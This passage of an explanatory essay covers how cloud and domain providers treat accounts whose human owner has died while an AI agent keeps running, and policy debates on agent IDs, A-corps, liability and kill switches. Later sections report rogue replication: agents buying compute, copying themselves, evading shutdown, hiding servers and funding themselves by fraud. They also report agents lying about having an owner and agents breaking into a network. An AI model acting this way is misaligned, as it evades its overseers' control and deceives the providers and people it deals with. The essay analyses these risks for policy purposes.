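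| DigitalOcean | Thursday 4 February, if it allows three days | Disable the whole server | Terminate at any time, with or without notice. No published date for deletion |
| Hetzner | Thursday 4 February, if it allows three days | Send a reminder, check the content, then lock the IP address | Keep the lock until the customer answers |

Each host could act on these dates at the earliest, and might act later or not at all. A one-day deadline is fairly common, however. Cloudflare's *Abuse report obligations* also asks for a response within 24 hours. In a 2024 copy of *Are There Any Restrictions on The Content Allowed on My Server?*, the German host Contabo gives customers 24 hours to solve the problem and reply.

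The last column of the table varies much more than the first. AWS could terminate the account in under five weeks, while Hetzner might keep the server running with its address locked for as long as the bill gets paid. The translator would then still be running, but no client could send it an order, and the man's card would continue to be charged if it still worked.

Even a mistaken complaint can have this effect. DigitalOcean doesn't judge copyright complaints, and relies on the customer to send a counter-notice if he thinks he may use the material. It has handled trademark complaints similarly. In June 2016 the National Rifle Association complained about a parody website, and DigitalOcean gave its customer, a platform that hosted the site, more than five days to respond. The customer left the site up, so DigitalOcean cut off the server, which took every other website on it offline. The customer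 then dealt with the complaint within two hours and got its access back. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Ben Uretsky, conceded in *Update on the NRA trademark complaint* that the parody had probably been lawful. A dead customer couldn't have responded, and would have lost the server anyway.

Getting a suspended account back can take much longer than losing it. Google Cloud acknowledges on its community site that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, and the person appealing must be signed in as the project's owner. At Hetzner, the customer has to ask for the unlocking through his account. The man who complained about the Christmas query had his address locked for about ten hours on Christmas Day. The lock came before the deadline he'd been given and may have been caused by a separate report. He got it lifted by contacting the company.

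A query about identity can be less dangerous than one about abuse. According to an undated reply in a DigitalOcean forum thread, *Question regarding verification and account locks*, a user whose account is automatically locked for verification loses access to the control panel and can't create new servers, but existing servers keep running. DigitalOcean shuts them down only when its staff started the verification manually after the user left messages about abuse unanswered for a long time. If that is still its practice, the translator could work through an automatic lock without its clients noticing. Other providers can be stricter. In 2018, Google demanded a cardholder's documents within three business days.

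### Ordinary events that need a reply

A provider may also need something from a customer it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The most common example is probably a replacement for an expired card. Banks and card networks often pass new card details to companies that charge a card regularly, but they can't do that once the bank has closed a dead customer's account.

DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* describes what happens next:

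1. The company tries any other payment method on file. If none works, it emails the owner and stops the account from creating anything new, but existing servers keep running.
2. If the bill stays unpaid, it emails again and powers the servers down.
3. If the bill still stays unpaid, it may delete the servers permanently.

A March 2026 copy of the same page listed 14 days between suspension and deletion. By the end of May, DigitalOcean had removed that figure, and it now publishes no timetable. At either of the first two stages, the owner can restore the account by logging in and paying. He then has to switch the servers back on by hand, so a stranger who paid the dead man's bill would also need access to his account to bring the translator back.

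Compulsory two-factor login has a different effect. AWS began requiring a second proof of identity for its customers' most powerful log-ins in 2024, and Google Cloud began phasing in a similar rule for its users soon after. These rules apply to people signing in. The translator uses its own key, so it doesn't have to enter a code and carries on as before. The man's niece may have his password but still have trouble signing in, because the code goes to a phone she has already cancelled.

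Tax questions can come up when a law or a company's structure changes. On 1 June 2026, AWS moved all its customers in Mexico to a contract with its Mexican company. AWS can do this without the customer's consent, so a dead customer there would have been moved too. But if the change led AWS to ask for tax details, somebody would have to supply them. DigitalOcean also requires customers to provide tax identification whenever it needs it to meet its own obligations. Leaving such a request unanswered is at least a breach, which a dead customer can't cure, though it might seem too trivial to end a contract.

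Hardware also wears out. When AWS finds that the machine under a rented server is failing irreparably, it emails the customer a retirement date and stops the server on that date. If the server's main disk is separate from the failing machine, as it usually is, the data survives and the customer can start the server again on new hardware. The translator can't do this itself because it stops when the server does. An agent that read the warning and had permission to rent servers could set up a replacement in time, but the translator stays on one server, so it might stay offline even though its bills are paid. Google can often move a running server to another machine without stopping it, so this is less likely there.

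Some hosts also rely on customers to read their email during routine maintenance. Bluehost, an American web host, may reset a dedicated server's password to carry out security audits if the one on file is out of date. Its *User Agreement* makes the customer responsible for keeping a valid email address and current password on file to avoid downtime from these resets. If the translator was already running, it would probably keep running after a reset, but nobody would be there to check.

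### An agent can answer its own email

An agent can answer for an account with no owner if the host's messages reach a mailbox it can read. The translator already reads clients' messages all day. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the company sends abuse notices to the account's primary contact and also to a security contact, if the customer has named one. It accepts replies by email and can grant more time in exceptional cases. If the man had named the translator's mailbox as his security contact, the translator might have dealt with the publisher's complaint by 9:05 a.m. on 1 February, sooner than many living owners would have.

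At DigitalOcean, an agent might not have to reply to a copyright complaint, because the company considers the complaint resolved once the customer removes the content. A well-built agent could therefore meet most of the deadlines in the table more reliably than a forgetful owner.

Queries about the customer himself are harder for an agent to answer. It can explain a log file, but it can't produce a dead man's passport or truthfully sign in as him. Google's appeal form is an intermediate case, with questions about what caused the problem, what the customer did about it and whether the behaviour was intentional. The translator could answer the first two very well, but the third only makes sense if the customer had intentions.

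An honest reply about the novel, even a perfect one, could also reveal that nobody was behind the account. If the agent told the host that the file was gone and signed the message "the translation agent on this account", an employee might wonder whom the agent worked for.

### Domain names have a stricter clock

The rules for domain names do require action when the account holder doesn't answer. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, sets the minimum terms for registrars, the companies that sell names ending in .com, .org and similar. Its 2013 agreement requires registrars to verify a new registrant's email address or telephone number within 15 days by sending a message that needs a response, such as clicking a link. If no response comes, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the name.

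After sign-up, a registrar must verify a registrant's details again if it has reason to think they are wrong, for instance because a reminder bounced. If the registrant goes more than 15 days without answering an inquiry about their accuracy, the registrar must suspend the domain name, terminate it or put it on hold. A cloud company in the same position may suspend the account but doesn't have to.

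This rule still doesn't require a living person. It tests whether anyone or anything responds at the contact address, so an agent that clicked the link would pass. An inquiry also needs a reason. ICANN has long required registrars to remind customers every year to check their details, but customers whose details are correct can ignore the reminder. Domain names ending in country codes, such as .de and .uk, follow their own registries' rules.

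The dead man's domain name could therefore last for years if he had paid in advance and his mailbox still accepted mail. Once the mailbox closed, the next reminder would bounce and the 15 days would start. After a suspension, the translator's website would not load for anyone who typed its name, even though the server was running and paid for. Any email address that used the name would also stop working. If his hosting account used such an address, the host's notices would not be delivered but would still count as received.

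DigitalOcean's acceptable-use policy requires customers to have valid and current information on file with the registrar for every domain hosted on its network. Out-of-date contact details for a domain would then breach the hosting terms as well as the domain registration rules.

### Google's exception for projects that still pay

Google Cloud calls a project without owners "orphaned", for example when all its owners' Google accounts have been deleted. Under its published rule, Google marks an orphaned project for deletion immediately unless the project meets one of six conditions. These include a link to a billing account and logged activity from software calling Google's services.

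The translator would normally meet the first condition and perhaps the second. Google deletes ownerless projects that are idle and unbilled, but keeps those that are being paid for. This is some of the best evidence in any provider's documents that a missing owner isn't in itself a reason to switch software off. Google does describe orphaned projects as "inaccessible", which presumably means nobody can log in to manage them.

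Google uses "owner" to mean a log-in with full control over the project, which isn't the same as a person responsible for it. The dead man therefore remains the owner until someone deletes his Google account. Google may delete a personal account after two years without use, but it exempts accounts with a current paid service, which might well include his. In case B, Google would never treat a project that belonged to the company's "organization resource" (its top-level record at Google Cloud) as orphaned, because it counts that record as an owner, even if the company has disappeared from every official register.

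### How long do forgotten servers run?

Companies have paid for many servers that nobody was using. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and Jon Taylor counted a server as "comatose" if it had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months. In a 2015 study of about 4,000 physical servers, they found that 30% were comatose. In their 2017 follow-up of about 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual ones, about a quarter of the physical servers and 30% of the virtual ones were comatose.

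These studies are old, and their samples came from companies that had let a software firm measure their data centres, so the percentages may not apply more widely. Every comatose server also had a corporate owner who could have unplugged it. But the studies show that an organisation can pay for a machine for at least half a year without noticing that it does nothing. A translator that serves clients every day would be even less likely to attract attention.

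More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell cloud security or monitoring. Orca Security's 2025 cloud security report classed nearly a third of the cloud assets it examined as neglected, meaning they ran an unsupported operating system or had gone without updates for more than 180 days. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 60% of the AWS user identities it studied had an access key more than a year old. The translator also uses an access key, and if nobody replaces or cancels it, the translator can keep using it long after its owner has died.

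Neither company measured how long an account lasts after its holder dies, and apparently nobody else has. Google Cloud offers a tool for finding unattended projects, including busy ones with no active owner. It reports them to the customer's administrators, which helps when a company's engineer has left but not when the account holder ran the project alone.

### When somebody reports a death

The AWS and DigitalOcean agreements don't mention a customer's death. Both ban transfers, but only DigitalOcean's ban mentions transfers "by operation of law", which it forbids without the company's written consent. An estate normally takes over a dead person's contracts by operation of law, so DigitalOcean could argue that the man's contract didn't pass to his estate. An executor would reply that she is standing in for him, not receiving a transfer, and courts have often accepted that view of an executor's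 position.

Companies that do publish a procedure usually ask for proof of the death and of the requester's authority. GitHub lets a user name a successor, who can take over the user's public projects seven days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary, but can't log in to the account. Google works with relatives and representatives to close a dead person's account and may in some circumstances release data from it, but it doesn't hand over passwords. If the niece has his Google account closed and he was the project's only owner, she may leave the translator without an owner, not knowing it exists.

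If she does know about it and wants control, she has to go through Google Cloud's recovery process for projects that don't belong to an organisation. Google must first write to every registered owner at every address it has. It waits at least three business days, or 72 hours, after each attempt, up to a week in total, but her uncle is dead and can't reply. She then has to prove that the project is legitimately hers, with evidence such as its creation date, configuration details, and approval from the person who manages its billing, who was probably her uncle. Google won't accept the word of its own account managers instead.

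Most American states have adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which lets an executor ask an online company to disclose a dead user's digital assets or close his account. The company generally has 60 days to comply after she supplies the required documents. The act protects the contents of the user's private messages more strongly, so she may get the files on the server but still be unable to read the inbox where the host's warnings went.

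All these procedures assume that someone with authority to act will come forward. Suppose a neighbour emails the host to report the man's death, and no executor ever appears. The host now knows that its customer is dead and may still be receiving $24 a month. It can either send 30 days' notice to an inbox that nobody reads or leave the server on.

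## Should every agent's account have a responsible person behind it?

Requiring a responsible person makes most sense for agents that rent a lot of computing power or could do serious damage. It's harder to justify for an agent like the translator, because a name on the account doesn't guarantee that a victim is compensated or that anybody can switch the agent off.

At present, a host that learns a customer has died can mostly choose whether to keep the account open. Some people would remove that choice by requiring every agent to register a person or organisation responsible for it. Others would let agents hold accounts themselves. There is also a case for ignoring identity and policing only what agents do.

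### The case for a name

In July 2024 Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic*, and he later discussed it on a podcast (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*). He worried that people would set agents going and forget about them. If nobody can tell who launched an agent, or who has the authority to turn it off, it may end up like a satellite abandoned in orbit. A dead satellite does no harm until something crosses its path, but the debris from one collision can cause others.

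This is a good answer to anyone who points to the translator's clean record, because the translator is harmless in its present circumstances and those can change. The company that supplies its language model might replace the model with one that behaves differently, or a client might send a document with hidden instructions in it. If the translator has no owner, there may be nobody to notice a change in its behavior.

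Zittrain didn't want the same requirements for every agent, though. He suggested that agents could wind down after a set time or number of actions, and that long-lived or powerful ones might need something like a licence plate, which cars have and bicycles don't. The translator would be hard to classify because it has little power but could run for decades.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people, so nobody should build agents with no human constraints. On that view, creating the translator to run without such constraints was already a mistake, before it needed an account.

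Most proposals for agent IDs are milder. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe an ID with two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string that refers to a particular running instance of a system, and the second is a set of attributes, such as safety test results, past incidents, or which other instances it has started. The attributes could include the user's identity, but Chan and colleagues think including it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. They say services should admit instances with no ID, perhaps with limits on how fast those instances can make financial transactions.

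*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the step that matters most here, identity binding. Somebody authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The link needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. The paper calls for the ability to make this link, "but not necessarily the requirement". In its example of a company run by agents, however, each agent has at least one human who can answer for it.

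The best-known work on agent IDs doesn't support barring the agent in case D, which admits to having no owner. The agent could carry an ID that gave its model and record and left the user blank. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent's developer and deployer as well as its user, and the developer and deployer may still exist when the user doesn't.

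"Know your agent" checks are the commercial version of this idea. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a product from Vouched that extends know-your-customer checks to software. Other companies sell tools that help websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. These products use incompatible credentials, and in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covered an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) includes know-your-agent checks in a scheme for financial markets that has no place for ownerless agents, because the agent acts but the legal principal is always a human or an institution.

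### How an A-corp would work

The most detailed proposal for a compulsory human owner comes from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*. They want a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work roughly like this:

1. A human founder registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A later change of owner takes effect only when somebody records it publicly.
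2. An AI manager receives the master key, a secret code that lets it act for the A-corp.
3. The manager issues weaker keys to other agents. One might be able to read emails but not spend money, for example, and another to buy things costing up to $100.
4. When an agent places an order, it signs with its key. The seller checks the signature against a public registry, which also shows what that key allows.

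The seller wouldn't normally learn the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop knows that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. Investigators could trace the order to the owner later.

They expect many businesses to want these credentials, but don't think demand alone would be enough. It wouldn't protect people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Some businesses would also rather not know who their customers are, and an agent could lie. They therefore propose eventually making registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions, and requiring businesses to verify the credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm. They also mention a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

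An agent with no human principal couldn't register, because the law would require identifiable human owners. Bayern's company with no members is designed to have no such owners. Arbel and colleagues say that an agent that escaped its owners and had no well-funded A-corp would be effectively "unbanked". Companies selling computing could refuse it and would have good reason to, since they'd get legal protection only by dealing with an A-corp. Under the full scheme, the translators in cases C and D would lose their hosts, even if both had worked honestly for years.

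In Case A, if the man had put his translator in an A-corp before he died, the A-corp would have been the account holder, and it would still exist. His stake would presumably pass to his estate like shares in any company. The registry might show a dead man as the owner until somebody recorded the change, but the host would still have a customer it could bill and sue. That improves on the present position, in which the host's customer is an estate that may have nobody in charge.

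### The case for agents as customers

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway, sees no reason for a human to hold an agent's account if the agent pays for its server by doing work that people want. He complains that AI systems can already think for themselves but can't act for themselves, because the services they need are built for human customers. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* presents his case and then argues against it.

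Salib and Goldstein, two of the people who proposed A-corps, make a more developed argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue for letting capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring claims, because an agent with something to lose and a lawful way of getting more has less reason to fight or cheat people. Their argument doesn't rely on AI being conscious.

Arbel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for A-corps. They think human owners often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do, so the law also needs to influence agents directly. Any agent with a goal needs money and computing power to pursue it, and a court that can take these away gives the agent a reason to behave. They answer the objection that software has no fear or desire by saying that it only has to act as though it were pursuing a goal.

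The argument about incentives doesn't depend on a human owner, because an ownerless company run by the translator would have the same property at stake. The A-corp scheme requires an owner mainly for a separate purpose, so that victims and investigators can find a person. Someone who accepted the argument about incentives could therefore reasonably want the A-corp without the compulsory owner.

COAI Research's criticism is strongest when an agent is running out of money. An agent with $3 left has almost nothing a court can take, and if it stops when its balance reaches zero, it has a strong reason to try something dishonest. The threat of confiscation is therefore weakest for the agents most likely to need deterring. COAI Research points out that Conway chose this arrangement, although the project describes it as "physics". Confiscation may also fail to deter an agent that behaves well only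 until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues answer that honest trade would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue agent. These incentives may reduce the danger, but they don't remove it.

Another worry is that many such agents could change the economy, even though one translator earning $2.30 a day does not. COAI Research argues that markets serve people only as long as people are the main customers. Arbel and colleagues reply that voters can tax A-corps and keep AI out of critical sectors. A-corps also have human owners who receive their profits, whereas an ownerless agent's earnings could accumulate without going to anyone. COAI Research would still let small agents operate freely, and would require human review only when an agent's money, number of copies or influence passed some threshold, and the translator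 would be well below any plausible threshold.

### The case for conduct rules alone

AWS and Google Cloud already have rules against spam, break-ins and fraud, and they can switch off a server. Someone could argue that this is enough, because a host only needs to know what a server is doing and whether the bill is paid. On this view, a translation agent that follows the rules and pays its bill isn't a problem, and the host can switch off its server if it stops doing either, whoever owns it.

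The strongest part of this case is about ordinary customers. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme wouldn't make people acting for themselves identify themselves any more than they do now. But that works only if a business can tell a person from an agent. An agent could avoid registering by claiming to be human, and Chan and colleagues warned in the 2024 paper that the puzzles websites use to keep bots out might stop working as AI improved. Once those puzzles stop working, the host has to check everyone. Hyperdimensional, which supports agent IDs, accepts that the system would need a unique identifier for human users too.

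Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host has a million customers, 100 of them ownerless agents. Fifty of the agents admit they have no owner and 50 lie. The host introduces an identity check that catches 40 of the liars but wrongly rejects one real person in 200. It therefore turns away about 5,000 people, along with the 50 honest agents and 40 dishonest ones. Most of those people could probably get through by showing another document, but some don't have one. The check could still be worth it if each of the 40 liars might have attacked a hospital, but it would be absurd if they were all translators like the one in case C.

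Identity records can also be stolen in bulk from a host, and someone running a website for a persecuted group may have good reason not to hand over her passport. Hyperdimensional supports protecting anonymous speech for similar reasons, and suggests that a system could confirm that a user is human without revealing who they are. It wouldn't extend anonymity to an AWS account with access to large-scale computing.

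*Law at the Speed of AI* reasonably replies that people often give an agent their own full credentials so that it can act for them. With a registered mandate, a website could see only what the agent may do, and so learn less about its owner. This would benefit people who use agents, but not people who don't and still have to prove that they are human.

### Who pays when a harmless agent does harm?

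Conduct rules are weakest after the damage is done. Suppose the translator has worked for a year and saved about $840, then mistranslates a lease and costs the client $20,000. The host can switch off the server, but that doesn't get the client her money back.

If the law treated the translator as a customer in its own right, she could sue it and collect up to $840. She might get the same $840 from an A-corp, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners lose no more than their stake. Courts could make the owner pay personally in some cases, such as when he had left the A-corp with too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Without an A-corp, a living man who ran the translator in his own name could owe her the full $20,000. How much she recovers depends more on the liability rule and what the owner can afford than on whether there is a name in a registry.

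Insurance might help her more. Chan and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that an insurance company could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions. If one translation in 100,000 led to a $20,000 loss, the expected cost would be 20 cents a translation, or $1 a day on five orders. The translator has $2.30 a day to spare, so it could pay that plus something toward the insurer's costs. Software can't sign an insurance policy, but a host could buy one for all its ownerless agents and add the price to the rent. That would protect clients without anyone having to find an owner.

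This works for careless mistakes but not for serious crimes, where people want someone to answer for what happened as well as to pay. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an agent that commits a crime for an anonymous user whose intentions nobody knows. The agent can't have a guilty mind in law, its developer may not have foreseen the crime, and anyone it hired may not have known what the job was for. Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, even if they had no bad intent, and finds holding the agent itself responsible unsatisfying in practice. But strict liability is of little use if nobody can find the user. This is the best argument for registration, and it applies most strongly to agents that could do something terrible.

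### Can the named person stop it?

Naming a responsible person helps in an emergency only if that person can do something. A rule that required only a name would allow the man who forgot about his agent two years ago, even though he may no longer have the password. It would also allow an owner who has lost the keys to an agent's wallet and may have no control over it.

An agent can misbehave even when its owner is attentive. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said recent incidents show that even the leading AI companies can't guarantee their models' alignment in every situation. The agents that got into Hugging Face's network belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-resourced owners in the world. OpenAI had the means to stop them because it controlled the machines.

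The host has that kind of control over the translator. It can stop the only copy in seconds without asking anybody. A responsible person could use judgement and fix a fault rather than shut down the business, but she isn't needed to stop the translator in an emergency.

But if an agent has copies at 20 hosts, no single host can stop it or even see all of it. A person who knew where the copies were would then be very useful. So would the IDs described in Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper, which could link each copy to the instance that started it.

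Under the A-corp scheme, the owner could also withdraw the money and dissolve the company. Other businesses could then refuse its agents' credentials. That would stop the agents from buying anything new, but a server with three months' rent paid in advance might keep running until the host turned it off. The "legal kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly ends an agent's authority to act but doesn't necessarily stop the program.

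Requiring a reliable way to shut agents down would therefore be more useful than requiring a named person behind every account. A host could make every large customer show that a person or a tested procedure can shut down everything it runs. An ownerless agent on one server would pass that test if the host's own off switch counted, while a forgetful human owner would fail it.

### Would only the honest agents lose their accounts?

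A host that asks for an owner but doesn't check the answer will reject the agent in case D, which told the truth, and may accept the one in case C, which invented a name. A badly enforced rule therefore rewards lying. Hyperdimensional makes a broader version of this argument, comparing a total ban on ownerless agents to the War on Drugs. It argues that if agents can't do lawful work, those that keep running will have to support themselves by crime.

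The comparison with drug prohibition isn't perfect. People keep wanting drugs whatever the law says, but an honest translation agent that loses its server stops running. Only an agent already willing to break rules to survive would turn to crime, and that willingness is not a reason to allow it. The argument is stronger for capable agents with long-term goals, because they would have a reason to look for another way to keep running.

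Supporters of registration can also reply that C succeeds only because today's checks are poor, since anyone can type an invented name into a form. An agent can't forge a signature that matches a key in a public registry, so under an A-corp scheme with real penalties, providers would turn away C along with D. Lying would no longer help an agent get an account, but the scheme would exclude every ownerless agent, harmless or not.

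Hyperdimensional's plan, which gives ownerless agents their own identifiers and blacklists the criminal ones, would reward honesty instead. A lawful agent would still face limits, particularly in the physical world, where it might not be allowed to buy houses or operate a bulldozer. A blacklisted agent, though, might return as a new copy with a clean record. Hyperdimensional considers tying identifiers to the underlying model, so that crimes by some copies could count against all of them. That would make it harder to start over, but the translator could then lose its server for another program's crime.

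### Agents outside anyone's control

Much of the concern about ownerless agents is about dangerous ones. In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire their own computing power, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents doing this on a large scale. It estimated that capturing 5% of the proceeds of one kind of email fraud would bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It accepted that agents could find it harder to buy computing power because they aren't legal entities, but it didn't expect basic identity checks to stop them. It also thought competent agents could probably hide most of their machines.

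In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that models struggled to pass identity checks, but those models are now well out of date.

Later writers have mostly shared METR's doubts about stopping such agents completely. Hyperdimensional treats their arrival as inevitable and predicts that groups of them will spread across dozens of cloud companies. Gong observes that software can already use decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains) without anyone opening an account for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 Anthropic report titled "AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter". If models can do that, a rule about cloud accounts won't cover all of their copies.

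Requiring a responsible person behind every account could still slow escaped agents down. A powerful model needs a lot of computing power, which costs money and is mostly in data centres run by companies that obey the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a model) are no more dangerous than DNA in a test tube until somebody runs them. An escaped agent that had to avoid every large provider would probably grow more slowly and pay more. It would also have to keep hiding, which would give investigators more chances to find it.

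Nearly all of that benefit comes from checks on large customers. A $24-a-month server can't run a leading model, and the translator rents its model from a company that can cut it off. Small accounts matter if an agent opens thousands of them, but a provider can look for that pattern without checking every customer's identity. Extending the requirement to every small server would put most of the burden on people and harmless programs, while an agent that had already stolen its own weights would likely be willing to use somebody else's account.
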